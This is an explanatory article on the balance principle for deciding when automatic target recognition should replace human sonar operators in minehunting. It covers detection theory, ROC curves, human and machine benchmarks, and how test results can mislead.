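# The balance principle: deciding when automation should replace human operators in detection tasks

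## What the balance principle says and where it came from

The balance principle is the rule that detection work must be divided between people and machines so that each detector's responsibilities match its abilities. A detector is any person or machine that decides whether a signal comes from a target, such as a sonar operator watching a screen or a program that marks suspicious shapes on it. Nancy Allen and Ronald Kessel of Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian military's research agency, set out the principle in a paper for a NATO symposium in Warsaw in October 2002. Their main case was minehunting, which involves searching for sea mines one by one with sonar, then identifying and destroying them.

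The paper addressed a practical complaint that sonar operators found the automatic alarms meant to help them find targets annoying and switched them off. The software behind such alarms, which finds and labels likely targets in sensor data, is called automatic target recognition (ATR). Allen and Kessel asked whether the alarm's job suited a detector of that quality. The more obvious responses are to improve the software or to tell operators to be more patient with it. They based the principle on detection theory and examples, and reported no experiment.

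*Evaluation of Visual Alerts in the Maritime Domain* (Roberts, 2009) gives the complaint some separate support. It describes much the same behaviour on Canada's Halifax-class frigates, where about twenty people work in the operations room, most of them at sensors. Audible alerts warn them of changes in the ship's systems and in the tactical situation. The alerts were persistent and gave operators little information. Operators tended to ignore them, or to turn the system off as part of the routine for changing the watch, which suggests habit more than momentary irritation. The parallel is loose because these alerts covered more than target detection. The study also tested a different remedy, a better visual display, which makes alarms easier to notice but not more accurate. In a first experiment, people responded faster to a static red bar at the edge of the screen than to a flashing red border.

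### The four outcomes of a detection

Detection theory sorts every decision by a detector into one of four outcomes. The right-hand column gives the usual consequence in minehunting.

| Outcome | What is there | What the detector does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Target | Raises an alarm | The crew can investigate and destroy the mine |
| Miss | Target | Stays silent | The mine remains, a danger to later traffic |
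| False alarm | No target | Raises an alarm | The crew spends time on a rock or an oil drum |
| Correct rejection | No target | Stays silent | The search moves on |

Two probabilities summarise a detector's record. The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the detector reports, and the probability of false alarm is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports as targets:

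$$P_D = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} \qquad P_{FA} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

Neither number means much without the other. A detector that raises an alarm at everything has a perfect probability of detection.

Both probabilities depend on the threshold, the strength of evidence at which a detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of probabilities it can reach as the threshold changes, with the probability of false alarm on the horizontal axis and the probability of detection on the vertical axis. A detector that guesses gives a straight diagonal line. The better the detector, the further its curve bows towards the top left corner, where it would catch every target and never raise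 a false alarm.

A single number, the sensitivity or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), describes how well a detector tells targets from non-targets whatever its threshold. The simplest model assumes that the evidence from non-targets follows a bell curve and that the evidence from targets follows a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

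$$d' = z(P_D) - z(P_{FA})$$

Here z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With a strict threshold, a detector with a d′ of 2 catches 50% of targets at a false-alarm probability of about 2%. With a middling threshold it catches 84% at a false-alarm probability of 16%, and with a lax one it catches 98% at 50%. All three settings lie on one ROC curve. Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms but doesn't change d′.

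These figures largely explain the operators' annoyance. Suppose a stretch of seabed holds 10 mines and 1,000 harmless objects that look something like mines on sonar. At the middling threshold, the detector reports about 8 of the mines and about 159 of the harmless objects. It classifies 84% of the objects correctly, yet about nineteen in twenty of its alarms are false. The strict threshold cuts the false alarms to about 23 but misses half the mines. Targets are rare in most military searches, so even when a detector does respectably on both probabilities, nearly all its alarms can be false.

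Operators can still be wrong to switch such a machine off. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an experiment on people working with automated aids, starts from the premise that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help them. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which concerns autonomous ships, applies the same four outcomes to the operator's decision to rely on automation. Operators with well-calibrated trust accept or reject the machine's advice appropriately. Poor calibration can lead operators to rely on it too much or too little.

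Leaving the alarm on can also do harm. A study of computer-aided detection in breast screening, published in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in July 2011 and reported by Radiology Today, covered 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. Use of the software was associated with lower specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears, or one minus the probability of a false alarm) and no improvement in detection rates. The result concerns one older generation of software and doesn't show what current systems can do, but it shows that the problem the sonar operators complained about also occurs outside sonar.

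### Responsibility, ability and the two ways to fail

Allen and Kessel used "ability" to mean how well a detector separates targets from other objects under given conditions. An ROC curve or a d′ describes this ability, which can differ for the same detector when conditions change.

As defined in 2002, responsibility means the costs and risks that a detector's alarms directly influence. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which usually includes blame. If a ship enters a channel because a detection program gave no alarm, the program carries heavy responsibility in this sense, regardless of who is morally or legally accountable if the ship hits a mine. The balance principle by itself doesn't settle who is accountable.

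A detector's responsibility in this sense depends more on how people use it than on the detector itself. The same program has little responsibility when an operator studies the whole sonar picture anyway, but a great deal when nobody looks at what the program passed over. Designers can therefore alter a machine's responsibility without changing its code, and Allen and Kessel described three design strategies for doing so.

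A detector can have too much or too little responsibility for its ability. Too much endangers the mission, because ships sail over mines the detector missed, or the search spends so long on false alarms that it never finishes. If nobody's actions depend on its alarms, the detector is pointless and only takes up money, screen space and attention. The switched-off sonar alarm seems to have gone through both conditions. It took up more of the operators' time than its record justified, so they cut its responsibility to zero by switching it off. That protected the mission from a poor detector but gave up any real targets it would have caught.

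### How a navy finds a mine

Navies clear mines in two broad ways. Sweeping cuts moored mines loose with towed gear, or sets mines off by imitating a ship's magnetic field and noise. Hunting means looking for each mine individually. The National Research Council's *Offshore Countermine Warfare* (2001), a chapter in a study of American naval mine warfare from about the time of the Warsaw symposium, explains that navies can't rely on sweeping alone because some mines respond to the change in water pressure under a passing ship. Magnetic and acoustic sweeps don't set these mines off, so navies have to hunt them.

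Hunting mostly means examining images made with sound. A sidescan sonar, towed behind a ship or helicopter or fitted to an underwater vehicle, sends pulses out to both sides and records the strength of the echoes. As it moves forward, it builds up an image of the seabed strip by strip. An object standing on the bottom shows as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, and the shadow's shape is often the best clue to what the object is. Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) combines the echoes from many successive pulses along the track, so a short instrument works like a much longer one. It gives finer detail, which doesn't blur with distance as it does in ordinary sidescan.

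The work then goes through four stages:

- **Detection:** the sonar picks up an object that might matter.
- **Classification:** an operator or a program decides whether the object is minelike.
- **Identification:** a camera or a diver establishes whether the minelike object really is a mine.
- **Neutralisation:** the crew destroys the mine or makes it harmless.

According to the National Research Council, the American ships of 2001 used one sonar to detect and classify objects. A remotely controlled vehicle on a 3,500-foot cable then found the object again with its own sonar, inspected it with a low-light television camera and floodlights, and laid an explosive charge beside it. Minehunting helicopters of the period carried a side-looking sonar that could detect and classify objects but not identify them, so they had to hand their contacts over to ships or divers. Detection and classification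 have often required separate visits too. AFCEA, the American military electronics association, reported that in a traditional search one pass detects an object and later passes classify it.

The stages matter to the balance principle because the consequences of an error depend on the stage at which it occurs. An early false alarm usually leads to another look. An early miss is much worse because the later stages examine only what the earlier ones pass on, so no camera or diver inspects an object that nobody flagged. The danger that missed mines pose to later traffic is called the residual risk.

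### Why a good laboratory score may not survive at sea

Allen and Kessel gave three reasons why military detection is harder than civilian pattern recognition, such as a machine reading postcodes on envelopes: the environment changes, the targets are unpredictable, and the consequences of errors change.

The seabed illustrates the first reason. Layers of warmer and colder water bend sound and change the range at which a sonar can detect objects. Hard rock, firm sand and soft mud return different amounts of unwanted echo, and the type and thickness of sediment affect how likely a mine is to bury itself. In *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's Naval Mine Warfare Centre of Excellence, told Marine Technology News that the more objects a search detects, the longer proper classification takes. The National Research Council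 said that where minelike objects are too dense and ships have no other route, hunting is likely to be very slow and sweeping may be necessary. It also observed that the density of such objects depends heavily on the sonar's resolution and signal processing. A d′ measured in one bay with one sonar is therefore weak evidence about another bay, or about another sonar in the same bay.

Navies can sometimes reduce the problem of clutter by comparing a new sonar image with an earlier one of the same place, made when the seabed was presumably free of mines. Anything that appears only in the new image is suspect. *Automated Change Detection in Streaming SAS Imagery* (Midtgaard, 2018) describes software that makes this comparison. The method suits a navy's own ports and regular sea lanes, but it is much less useful off a hostile coast, where the navy may have no earlier image.

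The second reason is that an opponent chooses the target. Mine designers have every incentive to make something the detector has not encountered, a problem postcode-sorting machines don't face. Even familiar mines are hard to learn to detect because so few examples exist. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), which adapts a general image-recognition model to sonar, still describes target images as scarce in operations against a vast background of clutter. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) is more hopeful. It reports that a model trained on only 1,170 unlabelled sidescan images matched or beat DINOv3, a large model trained on ordinary photographs, in a mine classification test. However, the test used image patches already cut out for the model, and the paper leaves searching a whole sonar image for future work.

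The third reason is that the consequences of errors change, independently of the picture on the screen. A missed mine matters far more in a channel that a troopship is about to enter than in one that no ship will use. An hour lost to a false alarm matters little after a ceasefire but may be ruinous during a landing. These changes affect a detector's responsibility, whereas the first two reasons affect its ability. A machine that was well matched to its job last week can therefore be badly matched today, even if its software, the seabed and the mines are the same.

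### The older habit of asking who is better

In 2002, designers already had a half-century-old way of dividing work between people and machines. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared what humans do better with what machines do better. Ten psychologists wrote the report, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, to help plan research on American air traffic control.

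Their comparison, now known as the Fitts list, has eleven entries. They judged humans better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation) and doing many things at once. Detection came first among the human strengths, supported by evidence that the eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, give the literal rule that follows from the list, which is to automate the functions that machines perform better and leave the others to people.

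The list supports giving a sonar watch to either a human or a machine. Humans are good at finding a faint pattern in noise, but staring at a screen for hours while almost nothing happens is routine work, which the list assigns to machines. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people in long, inactive monitoring tasks grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and they proposed that "in general machines should monitor humans" (a view that some readers were likely to dispute, according to the report's foreword). The same conflict arose in mine detection more than sixty years later. Chris Barngrover, who had worked on a system that combined image-recognition software with readings of viewers' brain signals, told UC San Diego, for *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface*, that human perception could do things that computer vision couldn't approach, but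 that computer vision doesn't get tired. People in that project did best on sonar images that the software had already screened.

The balance principle keeps the comparison and adds a second test, whether the ability is enough for the stakes. For example, if a port will tolerate missing one mine in twenty and its divers can cope with one false alarm for every twenty harmless objects, the job requires a d′ of about 3.3 on the simple bell-curve model. If the operator has a d′ of 1.5 and the machine a d′ of 2, the machine is better on the Fitts comparison, but neither is good enough under the balance principle for the job as specified. Either may be adequate for a less demanding job, such as a first survey in which somebody re-examines every doubtful patch.

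Critics of the Fitts list had noticed this gap. De Winter and Dodou collect their objections, including that the list ignores tasks that neither humans nor machines do well and tasks that both do equally well. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that trying to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou think this too harsh. They defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers automate, and they don't recommend it as a guide to engineering decisions. That defence seems fair, but it gives little help to a designer working with a particular sonar and harbour. The balance principle is more useful there but harder to apply. A ranking requires only a rough sense of who is better, while a test of sufficiency requires figures for the detectors and the stakes, which may be hard to get.

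One objection to the list also applies to the balance principle. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers don't have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that introducing a machine creates new ones in people, often unexpectedly. The 1951 report already included a warning that pilots who rely too much on an autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. An operator who leaves the first look to software may likewise get worse at spotting what the software misses. Anyone who measures abilities before introducing a machine will probably need to measure them again afterwards.

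The two approaches differ most over a machine that is worse than the person it would replace. Under the literal Fitts rule, such a machine would never replace the person. Allen and Kessel claimed that autonomous minehunting vehicles, though less able than human operators, might still improve on a manned system if keeping people out of danger lowered the costs and risks enough. American minehunting helicopters were a rough precedent. The National Research Council noted that they often went in before the ships because mines threatened them less, even though they could neither identify nor destroy what they found. But the helicopters still had crews and did not replace the ships. Allen and Kessel's suggestion went much further, and its merits depend first on how much less able the machine is.

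## Measuring what human and machine detectors can do

To measure a detector's ability, testers need sonar images in which they already know which objects are targets and which are clutter (rocks, coral, rubbish and anything else a detector might mistake for a target). The detector, human or machine, judges each object without seeing the answers. If it answers only yes or no, the test yields one pair of probabilities, or one point on the ROC curve. To get the whole curve, testers ask for a degree of confidence in each judgement. Most programs already compute such a score, and a person can give a rating, say from 1 for "certainly not a mine" to 5 for "certainly a mine".

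Each rating can then serve as a threshold. The invented figures below are for an operator who rated 100 targets and 100 pieces of clutter. The last two columns give the probabilities that result if the operator raises an alarm at that rating or higher.

| Rating | Targets | Clutter | Probability of detection | Probability of false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 2 | 29% | 2% |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 59% | 10% |
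| 3 | 21 | 15 | 80% | 25% |
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 93% | 50% |
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows all give a d′ of about 1.5, so they describe the same ability at four thresholds. Testers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. This operator's area is about 0.86, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

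Sometimes a test produces a full curve for the machine but only one point for each person. The two can still be compared, because a person whose point lies above the machine's curve catches more targets than the machine at the same rate of false alarms. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), an experiment in general visual search, compared people with image-recognition software this way and found that only the observers with high sensitivity beat the software. Whether people do better than the machine may therefore depend on the person. It can also depend on the threshold, since two curves may cross.

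Small samples blur all of this. If a detector finds a share *p* of *n* targets, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A detector that finds 16 of 20 mines has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take around 1,500 mines. Even a detector that finds all 30 mines in a test could miss nearly one in ten in the long run. These calculations assume separate objects, so ten pictures of one dummy mine provide less evidence than pictures of ten different mines.

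### Two human benchmarks

Ronald Kessel, who had written the 2002 paper with Allen, later measured human ability directly. In 2005 he and Vincent Myers used real sidescan images of 105 natural objects and 234 mine-like ones deliberately placed on the seabed. Ten people tried to tell the man-made objects from the natural ones, and their average ROC curve became the benchmark. Kessel and Myers then gave an ATR algorithm the same task. *Expect the Unexpected* (Guerneve and Mignotte, 2024) cites the study as showing that algorithms could potentially outperform expert operators at detecting man-made objects.

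So the premise that machines detect less well than humans was already open to doubt in 2005, at least for this task. But telling man-made from natural objects is only part of minehunting, and the library held more than twice as many targets as clutter objects, whereas a ship at sea meets more clutter than targets. With 105 natural objects, a measured false-alarm probability of 10% also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a small gap between the human and machine curves would be weak evidence of a real difference.

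Nobody had worked out how good a program for comparing old and new sonar images would need to be to surpass a person, so Lieutenant Jason Barrett of the US Navy tried to establish how well people do the task in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline* (2008). He used Microsoft Paint to remove every object from a real sonar image of hard sand, then pasted in crab pots, lobster traps and cement blocks to make ten pairs of "before" and "after" images. Each "after" image had two new objects, which students at the Naval Postgraduate School and members of the public had to circle. Thirty-one people returned the survey, which gave 620 chances to find a new object.

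Barrett expected clutter to make the task harder, but detection didn't fall steadily as clutter increased. People found 58% of the new objects on an almost empty seabed and 52% on the most crowded one, but 89% and 87% at two of the levels in between. He suggested that people may have put more effort into images that looked challenging. It seems at least as likely that the results reflect which objects were in each image, since the mix varied. People found the large lobster trap 87% of the time but the crab pot and the cement block only about a third of the time, so they would do well on images with lobster traps whatever the clutter. For the smallest object alone, detection did fall as clutter rose.

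The more useful finding is that participants differed widely in their ability to detect objects. In predicting whether a participant would find an object, a statistical model based only on the images was wrong 39% of the time. When Barrett added each participant's identity to the model, the error fell to 16%, or 24% in a check for overfitting. For the smallest object, the predicted detection rate was near zero for some participants and near one for others. Barrett concluded that planners, who usually rely on the sonar's characteristics, should also allow for the individual operator.

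The study is seriously limited as a benchmark because Barrett scored whether people found the new objects but didn't count false alarms. A participant who circled half the page would have scored very well. Without false alarm probabilities, no one can place his detection probabilities on an ROC curve. His participants also weren't a sample of trained sonar operators.

### The Australian blind test of 2013

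In May 2013, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) invited research centres, universities and contractors to try their ATR software on sonar images it had collected over the years. Entrants received 654 images with the answers, for training, and 11,202 without. The seabeds included sand ripples and dense clutter, and some of the targets were small or thin. *Lessons learned from the DSTO Sonar ATR Challenge* (Fawcett and Connors, 2014) describes how the Canadian entry performed. That entry came from the same defence research agency as the balance principle.

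Fawcett and Connors combined two older techniques in their program. The first was software designed to find faces in photographs, which they retrained on mine-like objects. It moves a window across the image and draws a rectangle around each patch that passes a series of checks. A convincing object gets many overlapping rectangles, so their number works as a confidence score. The second compared each spot with a template, a bright patch with a dark strip behind it, like an object and its shadow. An alarm required at least six rectangles and a template score of at least 1. They had about a week, and they chose both thresholds by trying the program on a few of the test images and looking at the results.

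The program found 39% of the 388 mine-like objects and raised about 7,000 false alarms. DSTO then released the true locations, and Fawcett and Connors could see what had gone wrong.

| Version of the program | Mine-like objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As entered | 39% | about 7,000 |
| No template, at least 6 rectangles | 85% | 40,448 |
| No template, at least 20 rectangles | 70% | 11,555 |
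| Rectangle count adjusted for nearby clutter | 70% | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second program added to re-examine the alarms | 70% | about 3,500 |

The template had caused most of the errors. Rocks and coral also produce a bright patch and a shadow, so the template accepted them, and it also rejected real targets. The second and third rows of the table show the same detector at two thresholds, so they show no difference in ability. The last three rows all have a detection rate of 70%, so the fall in false alarms from 11,555 to about 3,500 is a real improvement. Even then, the program raised about thirteen false alarms for each object it found.

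Fawcett and Connors reached the 70% figure once they had the answers, so it doesn't show what the program could have done on the day. They stressed how hard it is to choose good settings beforehand, and advised that a person or a computer should recalibrate ATR whenever it enters a new environment. A search operates at only one point on the ROC curve. Someone has to pick the threshold without knowing where the mines are, and a bad choice can make good software perform like bad software.

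The test didn't compare people with the machine, but the Canadian program may have detected some objects that people hadn't marked. Australian naval personnel had marked the true locations on the images. They had left some other images unmarked, although the position showed that a mine-like object should have been in view. The program made 54 correct detections outside the basic set of 388, apparently in these unmarked images.

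### Neural networks and the human expert

Neural networks have replaced the methods of 2013. *Mine-JEPA* describes how early programs for sidescan images relied on hand-designed features, such as the geometry of highlight and shadow, and often performed poorly when data were scarce. A neural network learns its own features by adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. In 2016, Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues still called the human visual system's ability to recognise objects of interest "unmatched" in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*.

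David Williams's *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021) reports networks that matched and even surpassed a human expert at classifying objects in synthetic aperture sonar images from real searches in varied places. The networks had a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than usual, which matters on small underwater vehicles with little computing power. According to the paper, this was the first large-scale sonar study in which an algorithm compared favourably with human ability.

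This is the strongest evidence that a machine can replace an expert's judgement of a sonar image, but the benchmark was a single domain expert, and Barrett's results suggest that the choice of person can matter a great deal. The task was also only classification, the second stage of minehunting, in which the objects have already been picked out, so the result doesn't show that the network can search a seabed.

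Newer networks are much better than Williams's tiny ones. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, trained fourteen large networks of six designs on image patches from three parts of the seabed, testing each network on the area they had left out of its training. Their main measure was average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the targets. The best network scored 89.5 out of 100, while one of Williams's tiny designs, retrained on the same data, scored 55.4.

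Moore and colleagues had expected larger networks to do better, despite an older worry in the field that a large network would just memorise a small set of examples. Training first on ordinary photographs helped every network they tried it on, and it helped more than training first on radar or ultrasound images, even though those look more like sonar.

The large network may well be able to beat an expert easily, but the two results don't establish this. The tiny network matched an expert on one set of images, and the large network easily beat the tiny one on a different set, Moore's test, which no person took. If that test was hard, an expert might also have scored far below their usual level.

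An Australian study had less favourable results for the machine. In *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images*, Chacko and Grabert (2024) had a network and an experienced operator sort the same kind of images by whether they contained a mine-like object. The network took a fraction of a second per image but raised more false alarms than the operator. Chacko and Grabert called it more "liberal", meaning that it had a lower threshold for reporting an object. Only a comparison of ROC curves could show whether the operator was the better detector. The network also seemed to improve with more and better training images, so the result depends partly on the data they had.

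On present evidence, a well-trained network is probably at least as good as a typical operator at classifying objects already picked out for it, provided that the sonar and the mines resemble those in its training. It is also far faster. It is much less clear how the two compare at searching whole images from an unfamiliar seabed, which is what a navy would ask of a machine working alone. None of these studies plotted separate performance curves for several trained operators and a current network searching the same unfamiliar seabed.

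### Ability depends on the place

On smooth, flat sand the background has fairly even brightness, so an object's bright echo and dark shadow stand out. Sand ripples also have bright faces and dark hollows. *Combining Model-Based and In Situ Performance Prediction* (Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack, 2007) describes how the brightness values of a rippled background overlap with the object's at both ends of the scale. This overlap lowers d′ even when the mine, sonar and program stay the same.

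Some mines may not appear in the image at all because they lie in the acoustic shadow of a rock or ridge or have sunk into soft sediment. If a quarter of the mines in a bay are hidden, neither an expert nor a perfect program can find more than 75% of them from the image. Sound that scatters off surface waves can also fill in the shadows in an image and, in extreme cases, wash out the entire image.

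The angle of view also affects detection. In Barrett's survey, people found the lobster trap, otherwise the easiest object, much less often when the second image showed the seabed from a track at right angles to the first. Human ability therefore isn't fixed either. But a person may be able to adjust to an unfamiliar seabed after looking at it for a while, whereas a program that doesn't retrain will not.

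Machine detectors depend more on their specific equipment than human operators do. SeeByte's *ATR System*, a product page for the company's mine-recognition software, says the software works only with the sonar and the range and altitude settings it was tuned for. When a navy buys a better sonar, the software may therefore detect mines less well at first.

Unfamiliar mines cause a similar problem. Guerneve and Mignotte, of SeeByte, trained one network on real mines alone and an identical one on about a hundred kinds of object, including anchors, tyres, lobster traps and some mine shapes. They tested both on 40 real images of man-made objects. The mine-only network's probability of detection was 30% lower on average. The broader network also detected objects absent from its training, including a bicycle, a plane and a triangular mine, but it raised false alarms on angular rocks. An enemy with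 a new design of mine would do better against the mine-only network. A navy that expects unfamiliar mines might accept more false alarms in exchange for a detector that looks for anything man-made.

Retraining can repair some of the loss. In *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data*, Williams (2023) trained a network on three geometric shapes and then adapted it to detect a fourth, a rectangular block. With only 50 examples of the block, brief extra training produced a better detector than training one from scratch. The same approach worked on a second sonar of roughly similar resolution. Fifty examples is a small number in a laboratory, but it is a lot of sonar images to have of a mine that an enemy has just laid for the first time. Guerneve and Mignotte add that retraining can take from a few hours to a few weeks and isn't always possible on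 the spot.

### Estimating ability during a mission

Planners need to estimate detection and false-alarm probabilities before a search begins, because the estimates determine how many passes they order. Gazagnaire and colleagues call such advance estimates inevitably inaccurate, since nobody can forecast the ripples, sediment and clutter well enough. If conditions are worse than planned, the search leaves more mines behind than anyone realises, while better conditions mean that the crew wastes time on unnecessary passes. The remedy is to re-estimate these probabilities from the sonar data as they arrive.

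The method that Gazagnaire and colleagues developed works from the look of the seabed. It splits the job into detection, which here means that the object is visible at all, and classification, which means recognising it as mine-like:

$$P_{dc} = P_d \times P_c$$

The software divides each image into overlapping windows about 1.7 metres across. To estimate *P<sub>c</sub>*, it works out an effective signal-to-noise ratio for each window:

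$$\text{SNR}_{\text{eff}} = \text{SNR}_{\text{image}} + 15\log_{10} A + 15\log_{10} B - \delta$$

The first term compares the brightest pixel in the window with the average one. *A* reflects how large the target would appear in pixels, and *B* reflects how many bright pixels the sonar's resolution would normally produce. The last term, *δ*, penalizes a confusing background, so it is small on smooth sand and large on ripples. Each value of the ratio corresponds to an ROC curve that the researchers worked out beforehand from synthetic images. The software looks up the curve and reads off *P<sub>c</sub>* at a fixed false-alarm probability, normally 10%.

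The estimate of *P<sub>d</sub>* starts at 100% and falls as the seabed gets rougher, which hides objects, and as the contrast in the shadows weakens. If 90% of mines would be visible in a window and the detector would recognise 80% of those, *P<sub>dc</sub>* is 72%. The estimate of burial has to come from another source because the image can't show how many mines lie under the mud. Gazagnaire and colleagues reported only informal validation, though the US Navy's Expeditionary Warfare Division chose the tool as its trusted model for defining what its systems could do.

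A more direct method tests the detector itself during the search. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes software that inserts simulated mines into the sonar images an underwater vehicle is recording. The software first estimates the shape of the seabed, places a three-dimensional model of the object on it and calculates the echoes and shadow the object would produce. A neural network then makes the result look like the output of that particular sonar. The vehicle's automatic target recognition (ATR) program searches the altered image, and because the positions of the simulated objects are known, the software can count how many the program finds. Repeating this many times with objects in different places produces a map of the probability of detection across the area.

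On their example image, detection was poor over marine growth and better on flat seabed, and it fell with distance as shadows covered more of the bottom. A map of this kind is more useful than an average. If a program finds 95% of the inserted objects on the sandy half of a bay and 55% on the overgrown half, the overall figure of 75% is misleading for both halves. SeeByte's control software can send the vehicle back over areas of poor detection at the end of the mission, which the researchers demonstrated in simulation. Processing each image takes between half a second and a minute, which is fast enough to do on board.

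In trials with several passes, they found that difficulty depends on the direction of view, so a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. They also built a second tool that sorts small patches of seabed into groups by texture. An operator can name the groups beforehand, for example as ripples or marine growth. With this tool, a commander can see why an area is difficult as well as how difficult it is. Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, used a map of seabed difficulty to divide real images between operators and algorithms, which is part of choosing the machine's role.

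Inserting simulated mines gives a fair estimate of a program's detection rate only for mines like those inserted. A program that finds 95% of simulated cylinders may still miss a mine with a new shape. The method also does not measure human ability, although a navy could in principle show an operator the same simulated objects on the same stretch of seabed and compare the operator's results with the program's.

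### How a test can mislead

Many tests contain far too many targets. According to R&D World, the brain-signal experiment that Barngrover worked on used 450 sonar images containing 150 inert mines from test fields in San Diego Bay, or one mine for every three images. The Australian test, also a collection for testing mine detectors, had about one for every 29.

Precision depends heavily on the ratio of clutter to targets. Moore and colleagues tested their networks on roughly four pieces of clutter per target. At its best balance of detection and precision, one of their top networks scored the equivalent of about 92% on each. At that ratio of clutter to targets, 92% precision implies a false-alarm probability of a little under 2%. The validation data they used to monitor training had 159 pieces of clutter per target. If the network kept the same detection and false-alarm probabilities on that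 data, only about one alarm in four would be real.

Moore and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best score on the test data, and they selected training settings partly by results on the same areas. Both practices are common in research and probably inflate the result a little. Fawcett and Connors had a stronger form of the same advantage once they knew the answers.

Test results also depend on how the ground truth is established. Planted mines give reliable ground truth because the testers know where they put them. But a newly laid mine may be easier to see than one that has been in the test field for months, since growth and scouring by currents change how an object looks. Testers can instead have an operator label the images, as Williams did in 2023. This brings in real clutter at little cost, but a machine can't outscore the person who labelled the images, because any mine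 that person missed counts as a false alarm when the machine finds it.

Researchers often simulate images of mines because real ones are scarce. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, explain that training needs many different views of a target, which can be prohibitively expensive to collect at sea. Simulated targets tend to be too clear. Guerneve and Mignotte found that at the same confidence threshold their network detected more of the simulated objects than of the real ones, which had duller highlights and softer edges. Lowering the threshold to detect the real ones brought more false alarms. A detector's score on simulated mines is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well it would do on real ones. Barngrover, Kastner and Belongie (2014), in *Semisynthetic Versus Real-World Sonar Training Data for the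 Classification of Mine-Like Objects*, found that classifiers trained on real images did better than those trained on semisynthetic ones.

Human scores are also biased, because the people in most experiments are rested. Barrett's participants looked at ten pairs of images. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each picture in the Australian test would need about 93 hours to finish. A short test with many mines doesn't create the boredom that Fitts and colleagues described in long watches. The machine's score doesn't fall during a long watch, so comparing it with rested people probably favours the humans. A fair test would measure operators late in a watch, with mines as rare as they are at sea.

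Relying on results at a single threshold is the most common mistake, but a summary of the whole curve can also leave out what an operator needs to know. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026), which covers finding small landmines from the air, points out that the area under the curve can remain high even when some false alarms rank above real mines. People who check the alarms in order of confidence will then inspect those false alarms first. The paper recommends counting how much harmless ground they must inspect before they reach each mine. For a minehunting crew, the equivalent would be the number of dives or camera inspections per mine.

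Comparisons between published results are unreliable because researchers rarely use the same data. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025), a survey of publicly available datasets, found no standard tests and no comprehensive public collection for target recognition. A navy that wants to know whether a machine performs well enough in a particular harbour will therefore have to test it there, using its own sonar and comparing the machine with its own operators.

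## Working out how much responsibility a detection task carries

Tests measure a detector's ability in probabilities, while its responsibility consists of costs and risks. Allen and Kessel gave no common unit for the two and no formula for when they balance. Without such a formula, people can call a system unbalanced after it has failed but can't show beforehand that it will fail. Expected cost, a standard tool of decision theory, provides much of what is missing because it combines a detector's probabilities with the cost of its mistakes.

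### The expected cost of a contact

A contact is any object on the sonar image that might be a mine. On average, the detector's mistakes on each contact cost

$$C = p(1-P_D)\,C_m + (1-p)\,P_{FA}\,C_f$$

Here *p* is the share of contacts that are mines, *C<sub>m</sub>* is the cost of a miss and *C<sub>f</sub>* is the cost of a false alarm. The first term is the chance that a contact is a mine and the detector misses it, multiplied by the cost of a miss. The second term does the same for false alarms. Both costs must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of ship time.

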